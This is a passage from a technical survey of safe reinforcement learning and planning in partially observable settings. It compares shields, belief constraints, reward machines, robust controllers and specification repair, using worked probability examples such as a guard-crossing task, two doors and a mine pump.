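Chen and colleagues conclude from the third version that the formula's guidance is a dominant driver of safety. But plain tree search was almost as safe as the complete system, which doesn't fit that conclusion. The map seems to make the agent take more risks, and the formula then keeps it out of danger. The complete system's clear gain over tree search alone is in progress on the task.

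REBA can also miss events. It updates the automaton only at near-certain beliefs, and it evaluates the propositions at the stored point rather than at the agent's true position. If the agent briefly touches a hazard between updates, the automaton doesn't record it. When Chen and colleagues made two mirror-image positions indistinguishable, no belief was certain enough to trigger an update, and REBA performed about as well as plain tree search.

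### Checking a recurrent policy

A recurrent neural network carries a memory from step to step, which suits it to POMDPs, but it is hard to prove anything about its behaviour. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) therefore extract a finite-state controller from the network and use a verification program to compute the probability that the controller satisfies the formula. If the probability is too low, the program produces a counterexample, a set of runs that accounts for the failures, and the network trains again on data aimed at those situations.

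Suppose the extracted controller in the guard example scans once and then crosses unless the guard is at post 0. It succeeds with probability 0.967, which is below the threshold, and crossings from post 5 account for 95 percent of the risk of failure. The counterexample therefore points to post 5, and the new training data show the agent waiting there. If the network learns to wait there and nothing else changes, the next controller succeeds with probability 0.998.

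The result is exact for the extracted controller and the model, like the recomputed probability in SCPForward. It doesn't apply to the network, which may behave differently from that controller. Retraining isn't guaranteed to reach the threshold, and new data about one situation can worsen the network's behaviour in another. The designer again needs a complete model, because the verification program needs the probabilities as input.

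### Reward machines with unreliable detectors

Toro Icarte and colleagues developed the reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards as it moves between its states. For the guard example, it could give a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the exit while the machine is in *running*, and no reward once the machine has moved to *failed*. A learner can then use ordinary reinforcement learning without a model of the guard. But the machine's transitions depend on which events have happened, and under partial observability this information comes from a detector that makes mistakes.

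Suppose a light sensor meant to respond to the guard's torch gives a false alarm in 5 percent of steps. If the machine treats every alarm as a detection, it moves to *failed* with probability 0.64 during 20 steps of waiting. After that, the agent gets no reward for reaching the exit, so it has no reason to leave its hiding place.

Keeping a belief over the machine's states avoids this. An alarm in the hiding place doesn't change the belief, because the guard can't see the agent there. On the open ground, an alarm raises the probability of detection by an amount that depends on what the agent knew before. Suppose the alarm sounds for 90 percent of real detections, and the agent crossed after seeing the guard at post 4. If the alarm sounds at the end of the second step, the probability of detection rises from 0.01 to 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15, so the agent has probably not been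 seen and should carry on.

The belief has to account for how the errors are related. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its hiding place is visible from post 2, where the guard stands for 20 steps. The place is either visible or not, so the probability of detection over all 20 steps is 5 percent. An agent that treats each step as a new 5 percent risk gets 64 percent again.

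### Choosing a method

| Method | What the designer must know | When the formula acts | What is guaranteed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (Djeumou and colleagues) | full model, demonstrations | during learning | nothing in advance, but the final probability is exact | repeated optimisation |
| Shield (Carr and colleagues) | possible transitions | training and acting | no violations | long waits, exponential computation in the worst case |
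| Constraint on beliefs (Wang and colleagues) | full model, reward | training and acting | the belief satisfies the formula, in theory | infinitely many beliefs |
| Sampling planner | simulator | acting | nothing, only an estimate | simulations at every step |
| REBA (Chen and colleagues) | simulator | acting | a bound under strong assumptions | simulations and a map |
| Checked recurrent policy | full model | between rounds of training | exact probability for the final controller | retraining that may not succeed |
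| Reward machine | events and detector errors | during training | nothing | many trial runs |

A shield is the natural choice when a violation is unacceptable and the agent can rule it out. If some risk is unavoidable, the designer needs probabilities, and computing the final policy's probability of success exactly is safer than estimating it from samples.

Only the penalty method in the table learns the agent's objective from an expert. A shield doesn't supply one. In the guard example, it doesn't determine whether the agent should hurry, so a designer would have to express the value of time in a reward. The expert's demonstrations could supply that value instead, so the penalty method and a shield complement each other.

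A combined learner would add the shield's support to its observations and set σ(a | z) to 0 for every blocked action. These constraints are linear, so SCPForward could handle them, although the extra observations would enlarge the model. The shield would also remove a weakness of the penalty method. The learner has to scan and can't match the expert's speed, so the outer loop may keep raising the weight on time. With the penalty alone, this can eventually lead the learner to cross blindly. The shield would rule that out, however large the weight became.

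## When the specification or the model is wrong

Penalties and shields both depend on what the designer supplies, which can be wrong in four ways. The model's probabilities may be inaccurate. The labels that mark a state as gravel or as a trap may be mistaken. The formula may omit something the expert cares about. The threshold may be higher than any available policy can reach. The learner can detect only the last problem when it computes its probability of success, because that calculation relies on the same model, labels and formula.

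### A sensor that is worse than its model

Suppose listening at the two doors indicates the correct side 70 percent of the time, but the model's figure is 85 percent. The learner waits until one side leads by two sounds and expects to succeed with probability 0.97. Its actual probability of success is 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 = 0.84, which is below the required 0.9.

| Policy | Success according to the model | Actual success |
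|---|---|---|
| Listen once, then open | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Listen as little as the threshold of 0.9 allows | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Wait for a lead of two | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Wait for a lead of three | 0.995 | 0.93 |

If a learner uses all the permitted risk, any loss of accuracy will make it violate the specification. Waiting for a lead of two keeps the probability at 0.9 or above as long as listening is right at least 75 percent of the time. A designer who doubts the model can therefore set λ higher than the task requires and accept more listening.

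Djeumou and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm assumes known transition and observation probabilities, and they leave a model-free version to future work. In the robot test, they derived the model from a ground-truth map of the simulation and set the sensor's accuracy themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when the model is wrong.

A wrong model also distorts how the learner interprets demonstrations. Suppose the expert, who gets the same observations as the learner, hears two sounds from the left and opens the left door, and the recording doesn't show what was behind it. The learner gives the trap a probability of 0.03 when the correct figure is 0.16, so it greatly underestimates how often the expert hit the trap.

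The agent can discover this error without seeing behind a door. If the model is right, the first two sounds of a run disagree in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5 percent of runs. If the accuracy is 70 percent, they disagree in 42 percent. Over 100 runs, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Counting successes in trial runs is more direct but needs more data. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.84 has about an 8 percent chance of succeeding in at least 90 of 100 runs, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in at least 360 of 400.

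*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) computes how much sensor error a given controller can tolerate before its expected reward falls below a limit. Allowing a larger error never raises the worst-case reward, so the algorithm can find the largest acceptable error by repeatedly halving an interval. On the two-door problem, an error of 0.0149 in the observation probabilities can reduce the reward by 25 percent, and an error of 0.0469 can reduce it by 85 percent.

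The probability of success is much less sensitive to the accuracy than the average reward is. With Kaelbling and colleagues' rewards and no discounting, lowering the accuracy from 0.85 by 0.0469 cuts the average reward of waiting for a lead of two from 4.0 to 0.8, but the probability of success falls only from 0.97 to 0.94. The reward drops mainly because encounters with the tiger, though rare, carry a large penalty. A policy can therefore keep its probability of success above a threshold of 0.9 while losing most of its reward.

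Kraske and colleagues also compare two policies for inspecting parts. One is designed for a machine with 99 percent accuracy, and the other for a machine with 90.2 percent accuracy. Both initially accept about 1 in 100 faulty parts, but the second tolerates a much larger loss of accuracy. The door example shows how this can happen. Suppose one agent opens a door after a single sound with 99 percent accuracy, and another waits for a lead of two sounds with 90.2 percent accuracy. Each has about a 0.99 chance of opening the right door. If accuracy falls by 0.05, the first agent's chance drops to 0.94 and the second's to 0.97.

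### Planning for a range of models

A designer can give the planner a range for each uncertain probability instead of checking a finished policy. In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) look for a controller that meets its specification for every model within these ranges. If the accuracy of listening lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst case is 0.7, and waiting for a lead of three meets the threshold of 0.9. But if the accuracy is really 0.85, this caution makes the agent listen 4.2 times on average, when 2.7 would have been enough.

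In larger problems the worst case is less obvious, and a range contains infinitely many models, each with its own constraints. Cubuktepe and colleagues use duality, a standard technique from linear optimisation, to replace these constraints with an equivalent finite set. They then proceed much as SCPForward does, but check each policy against the whole range.

One test of the method used a simulated spacecraft that has to avoid other objects in orbit. The probabilities of switching orbits successfully and of locating the objects correctly could lie between 0.50 and 0.95. For policies computed for a single set of probabilities, the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points across this range. Robust policies took roughly ten times as long to compute.

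In a second test, an aircraft had to avoid an intruder whose probability of accelerating in a particular direction was uncertain. A policy computed for a range of 0.4 to 0.6 succeeded with probability only 0.55 when the range widened to 0.2 to 0.8. The paper lists success probabilities of 0.997 for the policy computed for the widest range and 0.76 for the one computed for the narrowest. These figures are probably reversed, because a policy that achieves 0.997 across the widest range must do at least as well across the narrowest. If so, planning for the widest range raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.76.

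Ranges can make a planner too cautious if they allow each state and action its own worst case, as in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024). In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025), Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues instead use a finite set of complete models, one of which is true throughout the run. Their algorithm finds the worst model for the current controller, improves the controller on that model, and repeats. Hudák and colleagues also extend their neural-network method to such sets.

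In one of Galesloot and colleagues' examples, an agent has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It can't see its own position, but it can detect whether its current row contains the obstacle. Each policy optimised for a single place hits the obstacle at least once per run, on average, for at least one of the other two places. The robust controller uses only two memory states to work out where the obstacle is, and its probability of a collision is at most 2 percent for all three places.

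These methods start from a known reward or specification. Adding them to Djeumou and colleagues' algorithm would require more than a new constraint, because SCPForward describes a policy by its visitation counts, which depend on the model. With a range of models, a policy has many possible sets of counts, and the designer would have to decide which set should match the expert's features.

### Wrong labels and missing requirements

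A label error can make a learner fail even when its model's probabilities are all correct. The ground robot's software assigns a terrain class to each pixel of a camera image and builds maps that mark each feature as present or absent in a cell, with no measure of uncertainty. Suppose each "road" label is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and a route crosses 20 such cells. The route is free of gravel with probability 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, but a learner that treats the map as certain computes a probability of 1.

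Raising λ does not help, because the route already appears perfectly safe. The remedy is to model the labels as noisy observations, as in the POMDP for the robot test.

Omissions from the specification are different because the demonstrations can sometimes fill them. The true reward in the robot test was 0.2 for each step on road, −2 on grass and −30 on gravel, with −0.5 for each action and 50 at the goal. The net reward is −2.5 for a step on grass and −0.3 for a step on road, so a detour of 83 road cells is slightly better than crossing ten cells of grass. The formula ¬*gravel* U *goal* doesn't include grass. A learner with only this formula and a time penalty would take the shortcut across the grass, but a learner that also has demonstrations can infer how much the expert dislikes grass because one of the features measures it.

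If the drivers also kept away from a house to avoid disturbing its residents, neither the formula nor any feature would record that.

### A threshold that is out of reach

A memoryless learner at the two doors can't reach the threshold λ = 0.9, even with a correct model, but SCPForward still returns a policy. With a penalty of 10 per unit of shortfall, every policy below the threshold loses 10 × (λ − its probability of success).

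This is a fixed amount minus ten times the probability, so the formula now works like a reward of 10 for success instead of the minimum standard the designer intended. Raising λ to 0.99 lowers every policy's score by the same 0.9 and doesn't change which one is best.

Trying the underlying MDP first, as Belly and colleagues advise, also helps explain why a threshold is out of reach. In the corridor with the camera, even an agent that sees its position succeeds with probability at most 0.95, so neither more memory nor better sensors can make λ = 0.97 achievable. At the two doors, an agent with a full view always succeeds, so the limit must be either memory or the sensor. Adding two memory states is enough to meet the threshold, which shows that the limit was memory.

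Djeumou and colleagues say their method can easily be adapted to compute the best λ. A designer could first maximise only the probability of success, then set λ slightly below the result. Lowering λ this way makes the optimisation problem feasible but does not make the policy safer.

### When the demonstrations break the rule

In the robot test, the drivers often crossed gravel in their demonstrations, although the formula forbade it. The researchers knew that the drivers were wrong, rather than the formula, only because they had written the true reward. If the drivers had instead crossed gravel to avoid a flood they saw on the road ahead, the recordings could look the same to a learner that can't see the flood. A demonstration that looks bad may therefore be a sensible response to information the learner lacks.

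The algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. Whether the penalty or the outer loop prevails in the end doesn't indicate who is right.

A designer can look for conflicts before training by checking how many demonstrations satisfy the formula. If the expert's policy satisfied it with probability 0.9, five or more violations in ten independent demonstrations would happen only about once in 600 such sets. A count like that shows that the expert was not following the formula, but not whether the formula or the driving is at fault, so the designer then has to ask the drivers why.

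### Formulas inferred from demonstrations

Another way to avoid such conflicts is to infer the formula from the demonstrations. In 2017, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proposed a method that scores a list of candidate formulas. A formula scores well if the demonstrations satisfy it much more often than a random agent does. If all n demonstrations satisfy it and the random agent does so with probability q, the evidence in its favour grows by a factor of (1/q)ⁿ.

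Suppose the expert finds the treasure in all ten recordings from the two doors. A random agent that opens one door finds it half the time, so the evidence for "eventually treasure" grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The evidence for "eventually open a door" doesn't grow, because the random agent always opens one.

The same comparison can help choose between the strong and weak until. Suppose that a random agent in Avoid reaches the exit undetected in 5 percent of runs and stays hidden until the time limit in another 60 percent. It satisfies the strong until with probability 0.05 and the weak one with probability 0.65. Each successful demonstration multiplies the strong formula's score by 20 but the weak one's by only about 1.5. Favoring narrow formulas in this way is also risky. If the expert happened to turn left first in all ten runs, "turn left first" would score well too, unless the designer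 had left it off the list.

Other methods restrict the choice in different ways. Shah and colleagues (2018) used templates for conditions that must always hold, tasks that must eventually happen and the order of those tasks, and computed a probability for each resulting formula. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) assumed that the demonstrator was trying to keep a cost function low while satisfying an unknown formula. An otherwise unnecessary detour is then evidence of a requirement. But if there is an information gap, the detour may be a response to something only the expert could see on that occasion, and the learner may mistake that response for a permanent rule.

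A formula inferred this way can't provide information missing from both the demonstrations and the designer's assumptions. For example, if the recordings from the two doors omit the outcomes, they favour neither "eventually treasure" nor "eventually trap", even though this is when the learner most needs to know what the expert wanted.

The designer's list of candidates or templates can still add information. For example, it may lead the learner to conclude that red cells are forbidden everywhere, including in a corner that no demonstration covers. New demonstrations can also add information, as can sensors that were available only during recording. In Memarian and colleagues' 2020 method, the demonstrator answers whether particular sequences of subgoals complete the task, which provides information beyond the original demonstrations. But reusing the same demonstrations also repeats their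 mistakes. A formula inferred from the robot recordings would probably allow gravel, so it couldn't have corrected the route.

Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*) learned logical rules from runs of a POMDP solver. The rules link beliefs to actions and guide another planner's search. The solver already knows the reward and has the same kind of partial view as the planner, so the rules save planning time without supplying missing information.

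### Repairing a specification during a run

An agent may also discover after training that an assumption behind its specification is false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees the agent must provide. A program uses these assumptions and guarantees to build a shield that works as long as the assumptions hold.

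Their first example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no valid action left.

The repair begins when a monitor detects the violation. A learning program weakens the assumptions to allow what just happened, and a second program checks whether the agent can still meet all the guarantees. If it can't, the second program produces a strategy by which the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees. In the mine, the new rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. The system then builds a new shield and the agent continues.

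Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it could fail. They defined success as satisfying the repaired guarantees.

| Controller in the mine | Average reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the original shield, switched off when no action is valid | −747 | 0% |
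| Learning agent with the repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

The repair restored compliance and reduced reward only slightly compared with the original shield. The learning agent also earned more than the fixed controller because it could choose when to pump, for instance when electricity was cheap.

The second example is the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. In the test, oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level. Agents with the original shield almost always ran out, while those with the repairing shield never did. Agents with the repairing shield scored 59 on average, compared with 76 for agents that had trained with the correct shield from the start, but with only five training runs each, the difference may be due to chance. The repair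 dropped two of the rescue goals, which did not affect the success rate because it counted only oxygen.

Choosing which guarantee to weaken is a value judgement. Logic alone would allow the mine's controller to keep the pumping rule and relax the methane rule. The researchers chose the safer repair because they considered an explosion worse than a flood. The repair is automatic only after someone has set these priorities.

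The method also assumes that the agent can observe every proposition in the specification. Georgescu and colleagues don't state this as a limitation, but their system reads the truth of each proposition directly from the state. If a methane sensor gave a false alarm in 1 percent of steps, the probability of at least one false alarm over 100 steps of high water would be 63 percent, and a single one would trigger a repair. The procedure only weakens assumptions and guarantees, so it would not restore the original rule after a false alarm. Under partial observability, the monitor would need to estimate the probability that the assumption had failed, and use a threshold to decide when to change the specification.

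This kind of monitor would also fail to detect the faulty hearing at the two doors. Two contradictory sounds are possible whether listening is right 70 or 85 percent of the time, so no single run violates a logical assumption. The agent has to compare frequencies over many runs, and then the model's probabilities, rather than the formula, need correcting.
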